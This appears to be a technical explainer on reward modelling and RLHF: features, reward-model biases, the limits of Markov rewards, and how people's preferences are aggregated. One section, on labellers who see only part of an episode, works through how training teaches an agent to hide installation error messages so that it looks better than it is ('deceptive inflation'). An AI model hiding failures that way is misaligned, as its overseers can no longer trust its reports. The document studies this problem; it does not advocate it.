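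Sometimes people's judgement depends on what happened earlier, which the present situation doesn't show. Suppose a robot waters tomatoes, and a person gives 1 for the first visit to each plant and 0 for later visits. If the state records only the robot's position, the fitted reward after four visits to a plant is 0.25 per visit. With γ = 0.9, staying at one plant forever is worth 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.5. Walking to another plant two steps away and staying there is worth 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so the robot stays where it is.

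Enlarging the state to also record which plants are wet solves this problem. Staying at a wet plant now has a reward of 0, while walking to a dry one is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot moves on. The Bellman equation has the same form as before, but V, r and the transition probabilities all refer to the larger state. However, recording which of 20 plants are wet multiplies the number of states by 2²⁰, or about a million. Some preferences can't be expressed as a reward for single steps unless the state includes this kind of history.

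Context can be missing in the same way. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to carry a favourite mug close to the table, in case it slips, but doesn't mind how it carries other mugs. If the robot's state doesn't record which mug it is holding, the robot will average the two preferences. A language model's state includes the conversation so far, but not context the user has left out.

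### How one judgement reaches other states

A table with a separate reward for every state learns nothing about states that nobody has judged. Features allow a judgement to spread. Suppose δ is the difference between the person's number and the current reward of state s, and α is the learning rate. A standard update is

w ← w + αδφ(s)

A judgement about state s changes the reward of any other state s̄ by αδ φ(s)·φ(s̄), so it affects s̄ to the extent that the two states share features.

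In the coffee example, suppose both weights start at 0 and α is 0.5. A single judgement of −1 for a position over the laptop, (1, 1), changes the weights to (−0.5, −0.5). Every other position over the laptop now also has a reward of −1, though nobody has judged it. The reward for the bare desk, (1, 0), drops to −0.5 because the hand is at the same height there as in the position the person criticised. Bringing the weights to (1, −2) takes further judgements of both positions.

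The Bellman equation then spreads the change again to states from which the robot might reach those positions. A poor choice of features can therefore change behaviour in states far from any that a person has judged. Leaving out a feature merges states that people judge differently. If irrelevant features are added, states that people judge alike become separate, and each judgement covers fewer states.

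### Teaching a robot a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) proposed asking people to teach the missing feature directly. When a person pushes a robot arm to correct its movement, the robot calculates the most efficient push that would have changed its known features in the same way. If the person's push was much less efficient, the known features probably don't explain it, and the robot asks the person to teach it a new one.

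The person then gives feature traces. For distance from a laptop, they place the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and lead it away until it is far enough. The program assumes that the feature falls along the path from about 1 to about 0, so every pair of positions on the path is a comparison. The traces in the 2022 experiments had 31 positions on average, and a trace of that length contains 465 pairs. The program trains a small neural network on these pairs with a formula like the Bradley-Terry model, except that it compares amounts of one feature instead of rewards. Another term in the loss gives all the starting points the same value and all the end points the same value.

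Bobu and colleagues did not ask people to give the feature a numerical value at each position, because people do this unreliably and the robot would need a great many values. Once the program has learned the feature, it adds the feature to φ(s) with a weight of 0. It then goes back to the push that started the process and adjusts the weight according to how much the push changed the feature along the robot's path.

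The researchers tried this on a real robot arm with seven joints. With ten traces for each feature, the program learned most of the six test features well, including distance from the table and the angle of a cup. It learned only the rough shape of the most complicated one, which described passing over or between two objects. Training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly hard because the two were correlated in the data, so the researchers used just one of them for each feature.

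They then compared rewards learned with feature traces to those from a rival method, which trained a neural network on complete demonstrations of the task. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third. The rival method received more data, since a demonstration had about twice as many positions as a trace. The rewards learned with feature traces were still closer to the true reward in all three tasks, however many traces or demonstrations the researchers used.

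Twelve people who were new to the method also taught three features to a simulated arm, using a mouse because of the pandemic. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. When the robot lacked only one feature, learning it from novices beat the rival method, even though that method had expert demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot had to learn all its features from novices, it did not reliably do better than the rival. Errors in several features add up, and no choice of weights removes them.

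### Asking which movements are alike

People cannot always name the features they care about, let alone teach them one by one. Bobu and colleagues therefore showed people three robot movements at a time and asked which two were most similar. Two movements may follow different paths but both stay close to the table and far from the laptop. A person who calls them similar gives the program a hint about which features matter.

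The program turns each movement into a short list of numbers, φ, and measures the squared distance d between lists. If the person says that A and P are similar and N is different, the loss is

loss = max( d(A,P) − d(A,N) + margin, 0 )

With a margin of 1, the loss is 0 when d(A,P) is 0.5 and d(A,N) is 2. If d(A,N) is only 1, the loss is 0.5, and training moves A and P closer together and N farther from A. The program also computes the loss with A and P swapped, since the two are interchangeable.

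People can answer these questions without saying what they want. Someone who likes the robot close to the laptop and someone who likes it far away can agree that two movements pass equally close to the laptop. The program can therefore learn one φ from many people and then learn a separate reward for each person from ordinary comparisons.

In a simulated arm task, each movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, but the true rewards depended on only four features. Features learned from 1,000 similarity questions led to better predictions of preferences than any alternative tested, but features learned from 100 questions did not. A network with random features often did better than one trained in advance on other people's preferences, probably because training on preferences can pick up features that are merely correlated with what people like, which make it harder for the program to learn a new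 reward.

Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions about the simulated arm. The learned features predicted the true ones with about half the error of random features. They also led to better predictions of preferences, including those of a person whose similarity answers the program had not used. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to judge similarity when two movements matched in height but differed in distance from the laptop, because they then had to decide whether height or distance mattered more, which is a question about preferences.

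The researchers used the features only to learn rewards. They suggest also using them directly in a policy, which would let the same similarity judgements improve what the agent can distinguish when it acts.

### Reward models built on language models

A reward model for text has the same structure as the robot's reward, but nobody chooses its features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes the usual design, in which developers replace a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number. The score of response y to prompt x is

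r(x,y) = u·h(x,y)

where h(x,y) is the language model's hidden state for that text, often thousands of numbers long, and u is a list of weights. Training on comparisons usually changes both.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one comparison affects the score of a response that nobody has judged. If only u changes, the unjudged response's score changes by approximately

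η × (1 − P) × h(unjudged)·[h(winner) − h(loser)]

where η is the learning rate and P is the probability that the model gave to the person's choice before the update. A response gains if its hidden state is more like the winner's than the loser's.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, one for correctness and one for length. The winner is (1, 1), correct and long, and the loser is (0, 0). With η = 0.1 and P = 0.5, a short correct answer, (1, 0), gains 0.05, while a very long wrong answer, (0, 2), gains 0.10. The person may have chosen the winner only because it was correct, but the comparison helps the wrong answer more.

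This kind of spreading is useful when hidden states capture meaning well. Razin and colleagues trained reward models to favour answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four wordings of each, and then tested the models on new wordings. Ordinary reward models ranked all the new wordings correctly. Language models trained with DPO's loss, scored by their implied rewards, ranked the original wordings perfectly but got only about 2% of the new ones right.

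The difference arises because DPO calculates its reward from the probabilities of particular tokens, so making one wording more likely can make another wording with the same meaning less likely. On realistic chat data, ordinary reward models were also more reliable than the DPO type when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code, the DPO type did as well or better. In DPO, the policy and the reward also share hidden states, so training on a comparison changes the features of both.

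### How far training should move the features

The weights u start at random values, and early training can distort hidden states that were useful before. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested a way to limit this. They kept the language model's original output layer next to the new one and trained both on the same hidden states:

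total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

In the version that worked most reliably, the text loss trains the model to give the preferred response a high probability. The hidden states then have to stay useful for writing text while they become useful for scoring it.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version of a 2-billion-parameter model predicted correctly after training on 400,000 comparisons. HHH-Alignment tests judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains people's preferences between chatbot answers.

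| Hidden states | Same kind of data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Free to change | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Free to change, with the text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Freezing the hidden states did worst, so the original features were not enough for judging responses. The text loss helped a little on familiar data and much more on HHH-Alignment, where its advantage grew from 6.4 to 8.4 points with only 40,000 comparisons. It also reduced over-optimisation, although that test used a larger reward model in place of human judges. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method also preserves whatever the language model's features already contain, including anything people might not want in a reward.

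Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found inherited biases in ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used the models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even between two models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons.

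The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the base models gave these words before any preference training. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from different base models with identical data and settings, the difference reappeared and was hard to remove with more comparisons. One-word answers are an unusual test, but they show that a reward can depend on values that none of the labellers expressed.

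### Length, confidence and flattery

The comparisons can also teach a reward model to rely on the wrong features. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences, for simple cues that predict which response is better. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest cues for the rejected response concerned length and formatting rather than words. In the safety part, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal. A reward model could do well on such data without assessing the content. The search found no significant cues in the part on following precise instructions.

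To test whether a reward model relies on length, researchers have to change the length while keeping the content the same. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another* (2026). For each problem they produced a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words on average, and a wordier version of the correct answer with about 480. A reward model that judged only correctness would choose each correct version over the wrong answer equally often.

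None of the five reward models they tested did so. An older one chose the correct answer more often when it was long. The developers of several newer ones had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, but these models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models gave longer mathematical answers lower scores.

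Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, which lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. To test flattery, they used only questions that each reward model had answered correctly without a hint. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models gave the highest score to a response that agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time.

### Removing a feature from the hidden state

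If a bias corresponds to a single direction in the hidden state, a program can remove it without retraining. Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states of long correct answers, subtracted the average for short correct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. The program then removes this direction, p, from every hidden state:

h_new = h − (p·h)p

For example, suppose h is (3, 4), where the second number stands for length, and the weights are (1, 0.5). The original score is 3 + 2 = 5. With p = (0, 1), the new hidden state is (3, 0) and the score is 3.

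On RewardBench2, this reduced the correlation between length and score in the older reward model from 0.61 to 0.07, while the average accuracy of all five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the bias against doubt and the bias towards answers in certain positions in a list, though not equally well in every model. It failed for flattery because agreement with a wrong user and agreement with a correct user lay along much the same direction, so removing one removed the other.

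Other methods try to separate the features during training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that should not, which made scores less sensitive to length and flattery. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compared scores for rewrites of the same answer at different lengths. The extra length had little effect on its reward models' scores, which depended more on whether the answer was on topic.

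A sparse autoencoder can make the features easier to inspect. It rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds this into the reward model, so that developers can trace a score to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) uses the same technique to find features related to safety. These methods help people see which features affect the reward, but people still have to decide which features should affect it.

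### Deciding which features should count

That decision is difficult because good and bad features often occur together. Suppose people compare only complete, long answers, (1, 1), with incomplete, short ones, (0, 0). The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give a reward gap of 2, so they fit the comparisons equally well. To tell them apart, someone has to ask people to compare a short, complete answer with a long, incomplete one. The three sets of weights predict that 88%, 12% and 50% of people, respectively, will prefer the complete answer. But a designer will only think to ask for this comparison if they already suspect that length is a problem.

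Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the other features are known. They point out that preference data alone cannot fully reveal which features are spurious. For example, a long answer may be padded, or it may need the length to explain something.

They also found that correcting one feature can make another worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. A likely explanation is that hedging takes extra words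 and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so the penalty added to the existing training pressure against expressing doubt.

An ordinary test of the reward model would not have revealed this. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature, even if the true reward of every response is known. Developers have to train a model with the corrected reward, or use it to select responses, and then measure several features of the result. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it. Even a test that tracks length, confidence and flattery can miss a shift to some other feature.

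Changing the features therefore mostly moves the measurement problem elsewhere. Leading a robot's hand away from a laptop is easier than giving every position a number, and many people can share the resulting feature. But people still have to set the weights, using the same corrections, demonstrations and comparisons as before, and they have to know which features to teach. In both robot studies, the researchers told the participants which features mattered. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to teach a more abstract feature, such as comfort, even when they know they want it.

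## Why human preferences are hard to turn into one number per step

Even with the right features, a reward model can succeed only if r(s,a) can express people's preferences, which requires four things. Each person's preferences have to be coherent enough to fit on a numerical scale. The number for a whole course of behaviour has to split into rewards for single steps. The people who give feedback have to see and understand what matters. One reward function has to serve everyone, including people who disagree with each other.

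### Preferences that fit on a scale

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences fit on a numerical scale. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates their four axioms, which cover gambles as well as certain outcomes because an agent's actions often have uncertain results.

| Axiom | What it requires | How a person might break it |
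|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good | They cannot say whether a just answer is better or worse than a merciful one |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Their preferences go round in a circle |
| Independence | Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C | They set a limit on average damage |
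| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | They accept no risk of a death, however small |

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function that gives each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. To measure it for three answers, one can assign 0 to the worst and 1 to the best. If the person finds the middle answer exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, its utility is 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so one person's 0.7 need not mean the same as another's.

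Ordinary instructions can break these axioms. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot wants as many deliveries as possible, with no more than one damaged parcel a day on average. Plan A delivers 30 parcels a day and damages 1, while plan B delivers 50 and damages 2, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose the robot stands idle on half the days, chosen at random. Plan A then averages 15 deliveries and 0.5 damaged parcels a day, and plan B averages 25 and 1. Both stay within the limit, so the owner prefers B. Mixing each plan with the same chance of an idle day reverses the preference, which violates the independence axiom.

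Preferences can also form a cycle even when a person judges carefully. Suppose someone compares two answers by accuracy if they differ a lot in accuracy, and by style otherwise. Answers A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1 for accuracy and 1, 2 and 3 for style. The person prefers B to A and C to B because of style, but A to C because of accuracy. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce these preferences. If the three pairs appear equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance of each choice, although the person would choose the same way every time.

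Psychologists have documented many ways in which people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that people can have coherent goals even when their behaviour is incoherent. That defends the theory, but a reward model learns from people's choices, so it would need information beyond those choices to tell which were mistakes.

### Judgements that change from one day to the next

People's answers also depend on when and how someone asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) reviews sixty years of such findings. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their own earlier answers. In later experiments, people chose one option but rated the other higher. They also chose differently depending on whether a treatment was described as having a 90% survival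 rate or a 10% mortality rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same patterns in two datasets of people's ratings on scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases where one person rated two very similar exchanges. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases, and in 44 of those 136 the text was identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

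They concluded that 25 of the 44 cases were non-attitudes, where the person had no real preference but had to give a number. They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. One person, for example, gave scores of 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind at the time.

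The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful different requests are. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

People also change their answers when they repeat comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

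These rates are consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that choices are noisy. If a person chooses one response with probability 0.8 on each occasion, two of their choices agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Agreement of 73.9% corresponds to a probability of about 0.85, and 58.6% to about 0.71. Under this model, the people had stable but fairly weak preferences, and enough comparisons would reveal them.

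Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for some constructed preferences, but say it fails when people answer at random, because they have no preference to reveal, and when people react to the wording, because the reward model should not learn the preference they reveal. In PluriHarms, the errors also did not cancel out. People who were more consistent than average rated requests 13 points more harmful than the others did, and leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Nobody has yet shown that leaving out the most inconsistent people produces a better reward model.

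### From a whole course of behaviour to single steps

A utility can score a whole course of behaviour, but the Bellman equation needs a reward for each step. One could define a step's reward as the amount it adds to the utility of the behaviour so far. But this reward depends on the entire history, while r(s,a) depends only on the current state and action.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed as a reward of the form r(s,a). Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and can heat or not heat the room it is in. The household wants exactly one room heated and does not mind which. The state records only which room the robot is in. The two acceptable policies are to heat only room 1 or to heat only room 2.

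Suppose some reward makes both policies optimal. In room 1, one policy heats and the other does not, so heating and not heating must tie for the highest Q. The same is true in room 2. Heating both rooms and heating neither are therefore also optimal, although the household doesn't want either outcome.

In this example, no reward can make both acceptable policies even slightly better than the other two. Let h₁ and n₁ be the total discounted reward from heating and not heating room 1, and h₂ and n₂ the same for room 2. The acceptable policies are worth h₁ + n₂ and n₁ + h₂, and the others are worth h₁ + h₂ and n₁ + n₂. The values in each pair add up to h₁ + n₁ + h₂ + n₂, so the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than both of the others.

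*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the optimal set for some reward exactly when it consists of all policies that follow some list of permitted actions for each state. A reward therefore cannot require an agent to keep going in whichever direction it first chose if the state records only its position. It also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. The KL penalty in language-model training can favour such random choices, but it is not an ordinary reward.

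Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm for checking whether a suitable reward exists. For each acceptable policy, the algorithm calculates how often the agent takes each action in each state, counting later visits less. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The algorithm then searches for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same value and give a lower value to every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. In tests on small random environments with randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, some sets had no suitable reward in nearly every condition. This was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

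### What is wrong with these tasks

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) asks whether objectives that no reward can express are unreasonable or whether the axioms are too strict. Bowling and colleagues identified the axiom that the heating task breaks. It is a fifth axiom, which they added to the original four. Written in terms of utility, it requires that for any step t and any two futures A and B,

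u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Putting the same step before two futures may shrink the difference between them, but only by a factor that depends on the step. For example, if A is better than B by 10 and γ(t) is 0.9, then t followed by A is better than t followed by B by 9. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the utility has the form

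u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

This formula adds up rewards as the Bellman equation does, except that the discount factor may differ from step to step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had derived a similar formula from the requirement that earlier steps never change which future is better. An undiscounted sum of rewards needs a stronger requirement.

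In the heating task, it is better for the robot to heat room 2 unless it has just heated room 1, in which case it is better not to. The earlier step reverses the preference, and no γ(t) can produce that reversal. The household's wish is still reasonable. As with the robot that waters tomatoes, the problem disappears if the state also records what the robot has done. A language model's state includes the earlier text, so a reward can favour consistent British or American spelling.

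Risk aversion causes the same difficulty. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. A person who judges a policy by its average total minus more than twice the variance prefers the second policy, which the agent can follow only if it remembers the first result.

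Another possible answer is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that some combination of rewards can always describe a given set of acceptable policies, if the policies involve no random choices. But the agent then no longer has one number to maximise, and Bowling and colleagues point out that such objectives break at least one of the axioms.

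### Discount factors that people do not share

Reinforcement learning normally uses the same discount factor, γ, for every step. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that reasonable preferences may not fit a fixed γ. In the paper's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns utilities of 100 to the low path, 0 to the middle path and 50 to the high path, as well as utilities to four walks that include jumps. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the four walks with jumps give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Other fixed values of γ also fail.

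These preferences satisfy all of Pitis's axioms for rational planning, which allow the discount factor to vary with the state and action, and even to exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the agent discounts the distant future. There is always a reward with a fixed γ that gives the best policy and its correct value, but this reward can rank suboptimal policies incorrectly. That is a particular problem for human feedback, because people mostly compare behaviour that is not yet the best.

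Combining two aims with different discount factors can make an agent put things off forever. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which an agent can work or play each day. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two values.

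| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |

The agent values playing today at 0.5 and working today at 0.3, so it plays. It currently values playing tomorrow at only 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27, so it plans to work tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, the values are 0.5 and 0.3 again, so it plays. The agent plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

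Pitis proved that this problem is general. One natural requirement is that if everyone finds two plans equally good, the combined preference should rank them equally. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, this means that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the individual values. Another requirement is that the agent still prefers its plan when the time comes to carry it out. The combined value can then satisfy a Bellman equation only if its discount factor equals each person's, which is impossible if theirs differ. A household robot that serves an impatient person and a patient one therefore needs a reward that depends on past events. Pitis's version of this reward needs only one extra parameter for each person or aim.

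### When labellers see only part of what happened

People can also lack information that the agent has, such as when it searches the web or runs commands and they see only a summary. In the model that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, people see part of each episode, form a belief about the rest, and compare the episodes by the returns they expect. RLHF then trains the reward model to score behaviour by how good it looks to people instead of how good it is.

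One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time, and success is worth 4, a failure with an error message −3, a hidden failure −4, and not trying 0. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden errors. If the log shows nothing, the labeller thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent did not try, so such a log seems to be worth 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

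| Plan | True value | Value to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−3) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.8 |
| Do not try | 0 | −0.4 |

Training on these judgements teaches the agent to hide errors. It would learn to show them only if the labeller believed that more than 75% of silent logs came from hidden failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy looks better than the best policy because it makes people overestimate its performance by more than the best policy does.

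Labellers who are too suspicious can also teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Suppose a successful installation normally produces no message and is worth 4, while a failed one is worth 0. The agent can also print a long log that proves it succeeded, but the log is tedious to read, which lowers the value to 3. If the labeller thinks a silent log means success only half the time, silence seems to be worth 2, so the agent learns to print the long log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to prevent people from underestimating it. They proved that if people always see the same thing in the same state, and RLHF leads to a policy that is not optimal, that policy shows at least one of these faults.

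A program given an exact model of what labellers see and believe could correct for some of this. In four simulated tests where standard RLHF missed the best policy, a version given this model found it in three. The comparisons did not fully determine the return in the fourth test or in one of the three successes, which the researchers attributed to luck. In the installation example, labellers cannot distinguish a success with error-hiding from a success without it. Their choices reveal only the average value of the two, so a reward that strongly favours hiding errors can fit the data perfectly. In practice, nobody knows labellers' beliefs exactly, and they differ from person to person.

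### What labellers believe about the agent

Even people who see everything have to guess what the agent will do next, and in the driving study by Dandekar and colleagues, such beliefs affected people's comparisons. The researchers also calculated how much a wrong belief can cost. If a labeller's belief about the Q-value of one action is wrong by δ, the return of the trained policy falls by at most

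δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.2 can lower the total discounted reward by up to 2, and with γ = 0.99 by up to 20. The worst case occurs when the agent keeps returning to the state where the labeller was wrong. The proof assumes comparisons of single steps, no noise, and a separate entry for every state, so it does not cover neural networks, where one wrong judgement can also affect other states.

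Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief about how the agent will behave as the one that leads to the best policy training can produce from the available comparisons. If people could give unlimited comparisons without noise and the agent could learn any policy, they should assume it will behave perfectly. With limited data or a clumsy robot, they should judge by what the agent will be able to do after training, which nobody knows when the comparisons are made.

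### One score for people who disagree

The problems so far could arise with a single labeller, but another arises when people's preferences differ. Suppose a chatbot can give answer A or answer B. For 60% of users, A is better by 1, and for the other 40%, it is worse by 10. The average effect of choosing A over B is therefore 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. If everyone always picks the answer that is better for them, 60% of comparisons favour A, and the reward model scores it log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. If both answers were equally likely before training and the KL penalty is β = 0.1, the trained model gives A about 58 times as often as B.

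Noise in people's choices can reduce this problem. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities. People who gain 1 from A then choose it 73% of the time, while people who lose 10 almost never do. Only 44% of all choices favour A, and its score is 0.25 lower than B's. People who care less choose against their own interest more often, so their choices affect the score less. But this correction is not reliable, as the second column shows.

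| | 60% gain 1, 40% lose 10 | 70% gain 1, 30% lose 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of A | −3.4 | −2.3 |
| A's score minus B's, without noise | +0.41 | +0.85 |
| A's score minus B's, with noise | −0.25 | +0.05 |

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss by dividing the average utility of the best possible policy by that of the trained policy. It finds that noisy choices allow much better guarantees than noiseless ones.

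*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the problem more generally as hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is not given to the reward model, such as a person's identity, their mood or the instructions they were following. In its example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This helps most users slightly and harms a minority badly.

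They proved that no method can always recover the average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. But the reward model does rank responses correctly if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and that distribution is not too unusual. This could be roughly true of random mistakes, but it is not true of Pell Grants, where people differ much more about one kind of response than about others.

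### How comparisons become votes

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons has to combine their preferences, as an election does, and the combined preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's ranking is coherent. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these preferences, the model would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible, so it gives all three the same score.

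Siththaranjan and colleagues found that if every pair of responses is equally likely to appear, a reward model ranks responses by how often they win against the others on average, which is equivalent to the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, so the reward model ranks B first even though most people prefer A.

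| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C, A would have scored highest. Including a response in the comparison can therefore change which of two others the reward model scores higher.

People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claim to prefer C to B, B wins 40% of its comparisons with C. B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with an average of 60%. This matters if chatbot users know that their feedback affects training and want to influence the result.

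### What agreement rates can tell developers

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 72% of the time. That rate could come from people who share a preference but choose with some noise, or from people with different preferences. Two people would agree about 72% of the time if everyone chose A with a probability of 0.83, but also if 83% of people always chose A and 17% always chose B. A single score describes everyone in the first case, but not the minority in the second.

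Asking the same people the same questions again would distinguish the two cases. In the first case, each person would agree with their own earlier answer only 72% of the time, and in the second they always would. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ran such a retest and found that people agreed with their earlier answers only 68% of the time, so much of the disagreement between people in that task could come from individuals answering inconsistently. That rate comes from ten people and one kind of question, so developers would have to repeat the test on their own data. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even a small share of the questions would be useful.

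Retesting labellers does not show whether they interpret a question differently from one another, because each can still agree perfectly with their own earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. The remedy is clearer instructions, but people with different values would still disagree after reading them.

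### Asking how much people care

Numerical ratings could account for the size of each effect. If 60% of people report an effect of +1 and 40% report −10, a model that minimises the squared error learns the average, −3.4. Ratings would help even with only one labeller. Suppose one chatbot fixes a factual error in its answer to one question, and another improves the style of its answer to a different question. Comparing the answers to each question shows which is better, but not which improvement matters more.

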